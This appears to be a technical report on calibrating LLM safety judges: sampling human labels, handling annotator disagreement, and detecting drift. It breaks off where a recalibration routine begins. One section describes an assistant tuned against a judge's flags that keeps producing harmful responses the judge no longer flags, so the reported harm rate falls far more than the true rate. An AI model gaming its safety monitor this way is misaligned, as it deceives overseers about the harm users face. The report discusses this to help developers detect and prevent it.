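Nobody knows the probability that the judge is wrong about each output, so developers often use its confidence instead, which is risky. Suppose the judge rates a harmful response as acceptable with such high confidence that the response has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being selected for labeling. People will almost never see it, but if they do, it will count as 10,000 outputs and add 100 points to the estimated harm rate.

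In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) used GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose which texts people should label for tasks such as estimating how many news headlines contained misinformation. The margins of error were often large because the model was overconfident. In a separate test on survey data, targeted sampling based on a prediction model trained on few examples was less accurate than random sampling.

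A newer model's confidence was no more reliable. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict the rolls of 500 weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions. The model's average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information, and 15 when the description was nearly complete and the model's predictions were almost perfect. Sending people the lowest-confidence cases worked no better than choosing cases at random.

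The usual protection against bad guesses about the judge's errors is to mix targeted and random sampling. When labels arrive one at a time, Zrnic and Candès set each output's chance of being labeled halfway between its targeted chance and an equal chance for all outputs. In the running example, this gives every output at least a 1% chance, so no single label can move the estimate by more than one point. The margin of error widens only from ±1.4 to ±1.6.

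In the 2025 study, Li and colleagues use the data to choose the mixture of random and targeted sampling. People label an initial batch, and software uses those labels to estimate where the model errs. It then searches for the mixture with the lowest expected variance, allowing for mistakes in those estimates. In the study's tests, this was almost never worse than either method alone, and sometimes much better than both. The result depends on how much error the developer allows for, which Li and colleagues set by cross-validation. With a small initial batch, an even mixture is probably good enough.

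### Ignorance and real disagreement

A judge can also be uncertain because people disagree about an output. More labels would then confirm the disagreement without resolving it. Lail separates this from uncertainty caused by the judge's own limitations by treating the judge's prediction as equivalent to a certain number of human labels, which it estimates from past labels.

Suppose the judge predicts that half of people would call each of two outputs harmful, and each prediction counts as much as five labels. Nobody has labelled the first output, while ten people have split evenly on the second. Both estimates are 50%, so the outputs tie when ranked by total uncertainty. But one more "harmful" label would raise the first estimate to (2.5 + 1)/(5 + 1), or 58%, and the second only to (7.5 + 1)/(15 + 1), or 53%. The next label should therefore go to the first output.

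Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged how the two sentences in each pair were related. Each pair started with between zero and ten visible labels, and each rule selected a tenth of the pairs for more labels. Ranking pairs by the part of the judge's uncertainty that came from lack of knowledge reduced the error in the predicted label splits by 15.0 units, compared with 8.2 for ranking by total uncertainty. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels reduced it by 14.3 units, which was not significantly different from the 15.0.

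The simple rule needs some adjustment for weekly traffic, where almost no outputs have labels. A developer could instead count labels by harm category or type of request, and give more of the next week's labels to the groups with the fewest.

### Choosing labels to check a judge

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) selects outputs for people to label in order to measure how well a judge's ratings correlate with theirs. Several other models first rate every output, and the software measures how well the judge agrees with them. It then draws 20 random samples of the outputs, and people label only the sample in which that agreement is closest to its value on the full set.

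The idea is that if a sample represents the judge's agreement with other models, it will probably represent its agreement with people too. The researchers tested this with five judges and 15 sets of human ratings, mostly of summaries, stories and medical text, using five to 50 labels. The method's average error was 18.7% lower than that of random sampling, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy.

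They also report that the method beat random selection 83.8% of the time when errors were averaged over 40 trials. In a single trial, it came closer to the true correlation only 53.8% of the time, and with 50 labels the two methods were about even. The single-trial figure is more relevant to developers, who normally check a judge on one sample. The average error still fell, perhaps because the method avoids some very unrepresentative samples.

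This is most useful for an early check with very few expert labels. It doesn't estimate a harm rate. With yes-or-no verdicts, a sample of 50 from the running example would contain only one or two harmful outputs, no matter how well the software chose the sample.

### Dividing a weekly budget

With 200 labels a week, a developer could reasonably pick 100 outputs at random and target the other 100. The table shows what people would find in an average week, using the hypothetical second judge from earlier.

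| Labels | How the developer draws them | Judge's errors found | Harmful outputs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | At random from all outputs | 5 | 3 |
| 70 | By expected error | 29 | 10 |
| 30 | At random from unflagged outputs that the second judge flags | 3 | 3 |

The total is about 37 errors, compared with ten from 200 random labels. Nearly all of the 29 errors in the second row are false alarms, so without the third row the developer would mostly teach the judge to flag less.

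With the tuned method, the 100 random labels give the week's harm rate to within about 2.8 percentage points. The targeted labels can narrow this margin if the software records each output's total chance of selection across the three draws. They can also be used to train the judge afterwards, because its verdicts for the week are already recorded. The random labels should be kept for the calibration and test sets.

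Targeted labels make a poor test set because they overrepresent the old judge's mistakes. A new judge that was no better overall, but made its mistakes on different outputs, would look like a large improvement. Random labels avoid this problem and also let the developer check assumptions about where harm occurs. Three weeks of random labels would include about 277 unflagged outputs. That is close to the 280 that people would need to label, and find all acceptable, to show that missed harms add less than one percentage point to the harm rate, assuming that the judge and the traffic hadn't changed.

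Random labels also protect against false conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 social science labelling tasks with 18 language models and tested 21 combinations of human sampling and statistical correction. With 100 human labels alone, they found effects that didn't exist about 10% of the time. When they added the models' labels without correcting for errors, this rose to between 30% and 40%. Corrections reduced false findings to the intended level, but the tests then missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects. A developer comparing two versions of an assistant faces the same trade-off, and shouldn't claim an improvement from judge verdicts and targeted labels without weighting the labels to account for how the outputs were chosen.

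The division of labels between random and targeted outputs should change with the developer's needs. With fewer than about 100 labels a week, all of them should go to randomly chosen outputs. After a confirmed failure, most of the labels could go to similar outputs for a week or two, as long as people continue to label some random ones.

For very rare harms, labeling random outputs can only set an upper limit on the rate. If people find no self-harm content in 1,200 random outputs over 12 weeks, the rate is probably below 0.25%. Nearly all the examples for teaching the judge about such content will have to come from targeted searches.

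## Handling annotators who disagree

Correcting, adjusting and testing a judge all treat the human label as the right answer. But annotators make mistakes, and careful annotators can reach different verdicts on the same output. How a developer should handle a disagreement depends on its cause.

### Four causes and their treatment

Suppose an assistant tells a user the highest safe dose of a sleeping pill, and two annotators give the response opposite labels. The table shows four ways this could happen.

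| Cause | What happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One annotator skimmed the response or clicked the wrong button | Label it again |
| Unclear definition | The rule bans "medical advice" but doesn't mention doses printed on the packet | Add a ruling to the definition and relabel similar outputs |
| Missing context | The annotators saw one message, and the user had said earlier that she was a nurse, or that she wanted to die | Show annotators the whole conversation |
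| Different values or experience | One annotator thinks adults are entitled to the information, and the other has seen an overdose | Keep both labels and decide whose standard the judge should follow |

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a workshop paper, uses "vagueness" to mean that a concept is poorly defined and "ambiguity" to mean that context is missing. Either can leave an output with no single correct label, however careful the annotators are.

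To find the cause of a disagreement, the developer can ask both annotators to label the output again without seeing their first label. As Lail points out, one label per person per output isn't enough to tell slips from real differences. If one annotator changes their label, the first was probably a slip. If both labels stand, the written reasons usually show whether the annotators read the rule differently or assumed different facts. If they agree on the rule and the facts but still disagree about the label, they probably differ in values or experience.

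### Errors in the reference labels

Even careless mistakes can greatly distort the measured harm rate when harm is rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and an annotator misses 10% of these and wrongly marks 2% of the rest as harmful. She marks 27 harmful outputs and about 19 acceptable ones as harmful, so the measured harm rate is 4.6% instead of 3%.

The judge in the running example flags 90% of harmful outputs and 5% of acceptable ones. If its errors are independent of the annotator's, its measured sensitivity is the share of her marked outputs that it flags:

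(27 × 0.90 + 19.4 × 0.05) / 46.4 = 25.3 / 46.4 ≈ 54%

The judge's measured specificity hardly changes. A developer who trusted the 54% might reject a good judge, or rewrite it until it reproduced the annotator's false alarms. Correcting the total with Rogan–Gladen wouldn't help either. With error rates measured against these labels, it gives a harm rate of 4.6%, which estimates what this annotator would have found in all the outputs.

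Shared errors have the opposite effect. If the annotator and the judge both react to alarming words, the judge might flag the same 27 harmful outputs she did, plus the 19 harmless ones she wrongly marked as harmful. Its measured sensitivity would then be 100%, though it still misses three harmful outputs.

Most of the error in the first case comes from the 19 false marks, so it can mostly be removed by having a second reader carefully check the 46 marked outputs. If the second reader rejects all 19 and keeps the other 27, the measured harm rate is 2.7% and the judge's measured sensitivity returns to 90%. The second reader should check all 46, not only those that the judge passed.

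### Agreement statistics when harm is rare

Developers often summarise disagreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Krippendorff's alpha is built from disagreements instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. On a severity scale, it can treat ratings of 1 and 5 as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. For two annotators giving yes-or-no labels to many outputs, alpha is usually close to kappa.

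Both statistics depend heavily on how common harmful outputs are. The next table describes two annotators who each independently miss 10% of harmful outputs and mark 2% of acceptable ones as harmful.

| Harm rate | Overall agreement | Kappa | Of outputs marked by either, share marked by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 0.78 | 79% |
| 3% | 96% | 0.51 | 36% |
| 0.3% | 96% | 0.10 | 7% |

The annotators are equally careful in all three rows. Kappa falls because false marks make up more of the total as harm becomes rarer. A developer who compared a kappa of 0.78 from an adversarial test set with 0.51 from live traffic could wrongly conclude that the annotators had become careless. Overall agreement is misleading in the opposite direction, because it rises as the marks become less reliable.

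Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. If two people label 200 random outputs from the running example, the 95% margin on a kappa of 0.51 is roughly ±0.3, so the result can't distinguish poor agreement from very good agreement. Publishing the counts is more informative. Here they would be about five outputs that both people marked, nine that only one marked and 186 that neither marked.

A negative alpha can be a sign that an annotator has read the scale backwards. Janusko and colleagues used a toxicity scale on which 5 meant "non-toxic". With a short rubric, Llama 3.1 8B had an alpha of −0.54 against the human ratings, and reversing its ratings raised alpha to 0.39. A hurried human annotator could easily make the same mistake.

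### DICES and differences between groups

To see how far people differ over safety, researchers need many labels for each output. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected them for conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. DICES stands for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety, and the dataset has two parts:

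- DICES-350 has 350 conversations. All 123 annotators lived in the United States, and each of them rated every conversation.
- DICES-990 has 990 conversations and 173 annotators from India and the United States. Each annotator rated only some of the conversations, which gave 60 to 70 ratings for each.

For DICES-350, the researchers aimed for equal numbers of annotators in each of 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. They removed 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same rating. That left 104 people: 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Nearly half belonged to Generation Z. At the median of two minutes per conversation, rating all 350 would take one person almost 12 hours.

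Each annotator answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation and other concerns. A single "yes" made that annotator's overall rating of the conversation unsafe. Just over 60% of the overall ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. Because one "yes" is enough, even a low error rate can produce many wrong ratings. If an annotator wrongly answered "yes" to 2% of the questions, with independent errors, 28% of the conversations they considered safe would be rated unsafe.

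Which ethnic groups showed the most internal agreement depended on the statistic. By inter-rater reliability (measures such as kappa and alpha), Latine annotators agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. By the share of people choosing the most popular answer, White annotators agreed significantly more and multiracial annotators significantly less. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic characteristics influence safety ratings more than others. But each group had only 13 to 25 people, so a few unusually strict or lenient annotators could noticeably shift its results.

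A trust and safety expert labelled each of the 350 conversations, and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. The expert chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. The experts' harm rate was therefore 26 percentage points higher than the crowd majority's.

Most developers can't ask 104 people, and a small panel's majority label can easily change depending on who is on the panel. If 40% of people would call a conversation unsafe, a random panel of three has a 35% chance of marking it unsafe by majority. Two such panels would give opposite labels 46% of the time.

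*SimBench* (2025) uses DICES-990 to test how well language models simulate human answers, grouping the annotators by country, age, gender and education. In its sample conversation, a user tells the chatbot that he is fine, and the chatbot answers that he doesn't have to talk to it if he doesn't want to. The question is whether that reply is unsafe for any reason, which is open to interpretation. *SimBench* reports 173 annotators, so it appears to include the 13 whom Aroyo and colleagues removed for poor work. If so, a model would get credit for reproducing careless ratings as if they were the annotators' opinions.

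### Majority votes, experts and distributions

Disagreements are usually settled by majority vote. This gives every output one label and removes most careless errors if they are independent. But it treats a 51–49 split the same as a unanimous vote, and the people who understand the harm best can be outvoted. Suppose only 20% of annotators recognise a coded slur. A majority vote of three annotators will mark it as harmful about 10% of the time, and a vote of five only 6% of the time. Adding annotators therefore makes the label less accurate, and it would help more to use annotators who know the subject.

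Expert adjudication can catch such cases, and it suits a metric that reports how often an assistant breaks the developer's own rules. The experts who labelled DICES-350 also write annotation guidelines and oversee safety evaluations, so their labels should follow a company's policy more closely than the crowd's do. Expert labels are weaker evidence of what users would find harmful. To measure that, a developer needs labels from people like the users, even though the majority label may be more lenient than the policy.

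Another approach keeps all the labels and has the judge predict what share of people would choose each one. According to Lail, a judge that predicts 50% makes no error if half of people would call the response harmful. LeWiDi-2025, a shared task on annotator disagreement, also scores systems against the distribution of labels. Averaging the labels loses this information. Janusko and colleagues trained their judges on the rounded mean of three ratings, so ratings of 1, 5 and 5 would have become a 4, which none of the annotators gave.

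Estimating a distribution takes many more labels per output. If ten people split evenly, the share of the wider population that would call the output harmful could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Judges don't yet predict these shares well enough to replace the labels. On ChaosNLI, the sentence-pair dataset with 100 annotators per pair, Lail measured errors on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 2 (no overlap). Two groups of 50 people differed by 0.158 on average, and GPT-5.6 Terra's predictions were off by about three times as much.

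A guardrail has to block a response or let it through, and a distribution alone doesn't determine which. A developer can set a threshold for the share of people who object, for example 20% for instructions on self-harm and 80% for crude jokes. The earlier rule for weighing misses against false alarms doesn't supply these thresholds, because it assumes an agreed standard of harm. Setting them is a policy decision that the developer should document.

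The choice of rule affects published harm rates as much as it affects blocking. Suppose that out of 1,000 outputs, everyone calls 20 harmful, 30% of people call each of another 50 harmful, and nobody calls the rest harmful. The harm rate is 2% by majority vote, 3.5% if the developer averages the share of people who call each output harmful, and 7% if an output counts as harmful when at least a quarter of people call it harmful. A developer who publishes a rate should say which rule produced it.

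### Outputs with more than one defensible label

Majority votes and distributions usually come from labels for which each annotator had to choose one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) that forcing this choice can lead developers to pick the wrong LLM judge. When an annotator considers both "harmful" and "acceptable" reasonable, a forced choice records only one of them, and people and LLM judges may resolve such cases differently. The researchers propose letting both select every answer that could reasonably apply.

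The next table shows an invented example with two outputs. In it, a quarter of the people who consider both labels reasonable choose "harmful" when forced to pick one.

| | Only "harmful" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Only "acceptable" is reasonable | "Harmful" under forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 20% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Output B | 30% | 0% | 70% | 30% |

Suppose the developer wants to block any output that at least half of people could reasonably call harmful. 60% of people could reasonably call output A harmful, but only 30% could say the same of output B, so the guardrail should block only A. The forced choices are the same for both outputs, so collecting more of them would not reveal this difference. A judge that blocked only A, as the developer wanted, would score one point lower than a judge that passed both and matched the majority perfectly.

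Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice labels aren't enough to determine every rating an annotator considers reasonable, unless the instructions say how to choose when there are several. For yes-or-no labels, adding a "maybe" option solves this, as long as the instructions reserve it for outputs where both answers are reasonable. In tests with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected using forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected using the method Guerdan and colleagues propose.

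That is the largest difference they found, and some of the evidence relies on assumptions about the annotators. A case study in an earlier version of the paper used existing forced-choice labels for toxic online comments, so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who hadn't chosen "toxic" would have accepted it as a reasonable answer. The table shows how often two judges' decisions to allow or suppress a comment matched the human labels.

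| Assumed share | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

The figures for Mistral Small could come from a judge that called every comment toxic, because raising the assumed share makes more comments count as toxic. At 40%, the best judge by this measure could be one that suppresses every comment. Developers should therefore collect the fuller answers instead of assuming them, and still count false alarms separately.

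Even when both answers are reasonable, an output must be either blocked or allowed. Guerdan and colleagues say that whoever uses the judge should decide what happens to these outputs. A content moderator could suppress all of them, and another user of the same judge could allow them. The same rule then applies to every such case, whereas annotators who are forced to choose one answer each settle these cases privately. Some annotators may select both answers just to avoid a difficult decision, so the developer should check whether a few people account for most of these selections.

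### Five examples from one person

Several tools for adjusting judges can reportedly learn from about five corrections. If one person writes all five, the judge learns that person's standard, including any parts that colleagues would reject.

Suppose 70% of qualified people would call a certain kind of response harmful and 30% would call it acceptable. If one consistent expert labels all five examples that the judge learns from, the labels will agree and hide this disagreement, and there is a 30% chance that the judge learns the minority view. If five different people each label one example, there is an 83% chance that their labels conflict and reveal the disagreement to the developer. A cheaper check is to have a second person label the same five examples as the expert, which reveals the disagreement 42% of the time.

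Someone else should also label at least part of the test set, or testing won't expose the problem. Relying on one domain expert makes sense when the developer has chosen that person's judgement as the standard, though even one person's judgement can change over time.

The developer should settle disputed cases before using them to teach the judge, since conflicting examples may have made the judge worse in the Databricks study of notebooks. The original labels are still worth keeping because they show how many annotators disagreed with the final label.

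### More annotators or more outputs

With a fixed number of labels, a developer can have several people label each output or spread the labels over more outputs. The next table compares four ways to use 600 labels. It assumes that the true harm rate is 3% and that every annotator misses 10% of harmful outputs and wrongly marks 2% of acceptable ones as harmful. When three people label an output, the majority decides. The typical error combines the bias from wrong labels with the chance variation from sampling.

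| Who labels each output | Outputs covered | Average measured harm rate | 95% sampling margin (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 600 | 4.6% | ±1.7 | 1.9 |
| Three people | 200 | 3.0% | ±2.4 | 1.2 |
| Two people, and a third if they disagree | 294 | 3.0% | ±2.0 | 1.0 |
| One person, and two more if the first marks it harmful | 549 | 2.7% | ±1.4 | 0.7 |

Labelling each output once gives a narrower margin of error than labelling it three times, but it biases the estimated rate in a way that more labels won't fix. Rereading only the outputs marked harmful works best because few outputs need a second reading. The measured rate stays slightly too low, though, because this doesn't catch harms that the first person missed.

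If the annotators are more accurate, one label per output works better than three. If they wrongly marked only 0.2% of acceptable outputs, the typical error would be 0.7 points with one label per output and 1.2 with three. To find out which error rate applies, two people can label the same 200 outputs. They would disagree on about nine at the higher rate and about two at the lower one.

These figures assume that annotators make independent mistakes on outputs with a right answer. Extra annotators can measure a real difference of values but can't settle it. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions based on one rating per output differed from those based on the whole population's ratings for 30% of outputs. Collecting three ratings instead of one improved the choice of judge more than anything else the researchers varied. But a clearly specified task with one rating per output did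 as well as an underspecified one with three. The simulated outputs were far more contested than ordinary traffic, where nearly everyone would pass most responses, so extra ratings and clearer tasks would probably help less there.

A developer should therefore improve the definition before paying for more annotators. After that, 200 labels a week would cover about 183 random outputs, with two more readings of each of the eight or nine that the first annotator marks harmful.

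## Noticing drift and recalibrating in time

A calibration describes the judge, the traffic and the human labeling standard at the time people made the labels. When any of these changes, the corrected harm rate can be badly wrong without looking unusual.

Suppose a new attack starts to work on the assistant in the running example. The harm rate rises from 3% to 4%, and half of the harmful responses now come from the attack. The judge still catches 90% of the familiar kinds of harm but only 40% of the new kind, so its sensitivity falls to 65%. Its specificity stays at 95%. The flag rate is then

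0.65 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.074

or 7.4%, slightly lower than before. With the old error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction turns this into (0.074 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 2.8%. The developer reports a small improvement, although harm has risen by a third and the judge now misses 140 harmful responses a week instead of 30.

The tuned method avoids this error if its labels come from the current week, because it doesn't use the judge's old error rates. But 200 labels give a margin of about ±2.4 points, so the developer would need about six weeks of labels to get the margin below the one-point rise.

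### Five sources of drift

| What changes | First sign | Use of old labels | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs, for example through a new attack | Missed harms among random labels | Good for familiar inputs only | Label the new kind of input, teach the judge and recalibrate |
| The assistant | The flag rate jumps on the release date | Good for responses like the old ones | Label a random sample of the new version's responses |
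| The judge | Verdicts change on stored outputs | Good once the new judge has graded the same outputs | Estimate the error rates again and re-score past outputs |
| The human standard | People reverse their earlier labels, mostly in one direction | Good where the rule is the same | Update the definition and relabel the affected outputs |
| The assistant, through tuning against the judge | The flag rate falls but the human-labelled rate doesn't | Poor | Measure with fresh labels and a judge that had no part in the tuning |

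The judge's error rates may also change when a new version of the assistant writes longer answers, as in the earlier example. Lee and colleagues suggest letting the error rates vary with features such as length or style. Suppose the judge's specificity is 97% on short answers and 91% on long ones. If a third of the acceptable answers are long, the overall specificity is 95%. If a new version makes three quarters of them long, the overall specificity falls to 92.5%. A developer with separate estimates for each length can calculate this before anyone labels the new answers. This only works for features the developer has thought of, so people still need to label a random sample of the new version's answers.

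### When the judge changes

Many developers use a judge through another company's service, where the model behind a name can change without notice. A newer judge may not be stricter, or even better. Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* by having old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The last column of the table accounts for how much the top-ranked proposals change when the same version scores them twice.

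| Change of judge | Shift in average score (standard deviations) | Share of the top 30% that changed | Part due to the new version (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly by chance | 39% | 35 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 |

The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, so anyone who read only the comments would have thought it was working.

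*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer judges on 977 Brazilian exam essays. The average score changed in every pair, by 19 to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, rising in some pairs and falling in others. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found a robust gain from only one of the upgrades it tested, the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters in the Qwen3 family. None of the three studies covered safety verdicts, and a yes-or-no judge may be steadier than one that gives scores.

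Zhang and Yang recommend converting the scores if they have all shifted in much the same way, and re-scoring the old outputs if their order has changed. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score should not be used. Their check uses 48 labelled proposals and about 200 judge calls. They set its thresholds after seeing some of the results above, then applied them unchanged to two commercial upgrades. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's larger model was more lenient than its smaller one. Both upgrades met the check's criteria for converting the scores.

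For the GPT pair, they then scored many more proposals. The two versions put 33% of them on different sides of the cutoff. Converting the scores only reduced this to 19%, because a conversion doesn't change the order in which a version ranks the proposals.

With a yes-or-no judge, the developer can check the new version by running it on the existing calibration set.

### When the human standard changes

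People's idea of harm can change too, sometimes because of the labelling itself. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a model's outputs, mostly lists of well-known names it had picked out of tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two had required every item on a list to be a proper noun, but after seeing more lists they wanted to require only that most were. One said they had marked outputs as bad just to be consistent with their earlier grades.

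Participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so this is better evidence about the first hour of labelling than about a team with a settled definition. But Shankar and colleagues argue that more time wouldn't have settled the criteria, because the criteria depend on the outputs people see, and a new model produces different outputs. Sunkavalli notes that drift among human graders is also a familiar problem in educational testing.

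Suppose the team in the running example decides that responses giving doses of medicine without a warning are harmful. This adds 50 responses a week to the harmful total, and the judge passes nearly all of them. The harm rate is now 3.5% and the judge's sensitivity is 78%, but the flag rate hasn't changed, so the old correction still gives a harm rate of 3%.

A decision like that is at least visible. To notice a gradual change, the developer can mix 20 old borderline outputs into each week's batch without marking them as old. If people normally reverse 5% of the earlier labels on such outputs through carelessness, they will reverse about three of the 60 in three weeks. If they reverse 12, and nearly all go from acceptable to harmful, the standard has probably become stricter, because careless reversals would go in both directions.

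### When the assistant learns to pass the judge

Suppose the developer trains the assistant to avoid the judge's flags. Of the 270 harmful responses that the judge used to catch each week, 100 become harmless and another 100 stay harmful but are no longer flagged. The judge now catches 70 of the 200 harmful responses that remain. The flag rate falls to 5.6%, which the old correction converts to a harm rate of 0.7%, although the true rate is 2%. The true rate has fallen by a third, but the developer reports a fall of more than three quarters.

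Choosing between versions of the assistant by their flag rates can have the same effect, but more slowly. If the assistant also learns to avoid false alarms, the flag rate may drop below 5% and the corrected rate below zero, which should make the developer suspicious.

Zhang and Yang looked for this effect by having a model revise research proposals over six rounds with a judge in the loop. In 20 paired comparisons, the revised proposals showed no clear advantage over a control group. But a model has far fewer chances to find a judge's weaknesses in six rounds without memory of earlier ones than in training on thousands of the judge's verdicts. It is therefore safer to use separate judges for training and measurement, and to have people label random outputs from each new version.

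### What each detector can see

The next table compares four ways of noticing a problem in the running example. The second column covers the case where the new attack appears. The third covers the case where a new version of the judge has a sensitivity of 65% while the harm rate stays at 3%.

| Detector | New attack | Changed judge |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly flag rate, normally 7.55% | 7.4% | 6.8% |
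| 30 random labels a week | One missed harm every two to three weeks | One missed harm about every three weeks |
| Rerunning the judge on 50 known harmful outputs | 45 caught, as before | 32 or 33 caught instead of 45 |
| Novelty score | An unfamiliar group of inputs, if the attack looks unusual | Nothing |

The flag rate varies by about half a point from week to week by chance, so the attack doesn't show in it. Each week's thirty random labels contain about one harmful output. Even before the attack, they would reveal a missed harm about once every 11 weeks, so a single miss is weak evidence of an attack.

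Rerunning known cases shows immediately that the judge has changed, but it can't reveal the attack, because the set contains no examples of it. The set should also include about 200 acceptable outputs, to reveal a fall in specificity.

Novelty scores, like the one in SESG, detect unfamiliar inputs but not errors. A rush of questions about a new tax form would look unfamiliar even if the metric scored them correctly, so people still have to check each new group of inputs.

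These checks are a good use of labels. If people find 30 harmful responses in the suspicious group and the judge caught only 12 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity to the attack is 23% to 59%, which is clearly below 90%. If most of the group is harmful, a day's labelling may be enough to show this.

### Checking every week without inflating false alarms

A developer who runs a new test at the 5% level every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weeks are independent. Retesting a rolling window after every new label is also unreliable. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tried this on streams of judge scores in which nothing had changed and found false alarms on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

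A test martingale lets the developer look as often as they like. It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose that 0.3% of all outputs are normally missed harms, as in the running example. The developer starts with a capital of 1, and after each random label multiplies it by

1 + λ(x − 0.003)

Here x is 1 if the output is a missed harm and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, which the developer must choose before seeing the label. If the miss rate is 0.3%, x − 0.003 averages zero, so the multiplier averages 1 and no betting strategy makes money on average.

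Ville's inequality then limits false alarms. If the capital starts at 1, never goes negative and doesn't grow on average, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 20 would finish with more than 1 on average. So if the developer raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false one is at most 5%, however often they check.

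The best λ depends on the size of the change the developer wants to catch. The new attack raises the miss rate to 1.4%, and the λ that makes capital grow fastest at that rate is

λ = (0.014 − 0.003) / (0.003 × 0.997) = 3.68

Each missed harm then multiplies the capital by 4.67, and every other label multiplies it by 0.989. The developer raises an alarm after three missed harms in the first 149 labels, four in the first 289 or five in the first 429. If the attack is present from the start, the alarm takes about 340 labels on average. Collecting that many takes less than two weeks at 200 random labels a week, but 11 weeks at 30.

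The test has some practical difficulties:

- The developer rarely knows the normal miss rate precisely. Betting against a limit of 0.5% instead of 0.3% allows for some uncertainty, but the average time to an alarm rises to about 620 labels.
- Capital drains away while nothing is wrong. After 600 labels with two missed harms, it is down to about 0.03, and an attack that starts then takes about 670 more labels to detect. Starting again from 1 every quarter limits the delay, but the chance of a false alarm in a year can then be as high as 20%.
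- Labelling mistakes can swamp the signal. If people wrongly mark 2% of acceptable outputs as harmful, about 1.8% of random labels will look like missed harms. A second person should therefore confirm each one before it counts.

### Telling a changed judge from a worse assistant

Li uses the same kind of bet to find out whether the judge or the assistant has changed. The method starts with 200 outputs that have fixed human labels. After every five new outputs, the current judge rescores one of the 200, and the software bets on whether the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels has changed. Changes to the assistant can't alter those 200 outputs, so a change in the gap must come from the judge.

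A second set of bets uses the scores of new outputs to test for a fall in quality. A stricter judge can trigger alarms from both sets, because it also lowers the scores of new outputs. The software attributes the alarms to the judge if the alarm on the fixed outputs comes first, or if it follows the alarm on new outputs within a set number of outputs, such as 300.

Li tested the method on a real change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on the other. When it had only 50 fixed outputs and re-scored one after every 20 new outputs, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

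A stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores. With a 300-output allowance, the method correctly identified the judge as the problem in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in every run on the second. The assistant had also got worse in half of these runs, but the method can't report both problems at once, so the developer still has to check the assistant after an alarm about the judge.

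These runs replayed existing data in streams of 1,200 outputs, so they are not evidence from a live service. A small team could more simply rerun its judge on all the fixed outputs every week, which takes only a few hundred calls.

### Fixed schedules and triggers

Kleinkop and colleagues compared scheduled updates to a judge's prompt with triggered ones. They fed the judge 500 conversation turns and abruptly changed the mix of human scores after turn 214. The scheduled updates came at increasing intervals, so the first one after the change came at turn 265.

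Just after the change, every method of rewriting the prompt lost some of its advantage over the original prompt. Among the tests described in detail, GPT-5.4 nano with rewritten scoring rules was hit hardest, going from 58% less error than the original prompt to 12% more. By the end, its error was again lower than the original prompt's, by 25%. The rewriting may have fitted the prompt too closely to the earlier conversations, but the researchers couldn't confirm this.

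Triggered updates usually did better than updates on a fixed schedule. When the software updated the prompt as soon as the average error over the last 20 labels reached 0.4 points, the judge's error over the whole stream was 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. With another optimiser, it was 0.49 compared with 0.59. Triggered updates were more frequent, so they cost more, and they required an immediate human score for every turn.

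A trigger based on overall error would work badly for rare harms. In the running example, the new attack raises the judge's overall error rate only from 5.2% to 6.2%, because most of its errors are still false alarms. A random sample of twenty labels would reveal about one judge error both before and after the attack. The trigger should therefore count missed harms separately.

### A recalibration routine

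A small team could combine these checks as follows:

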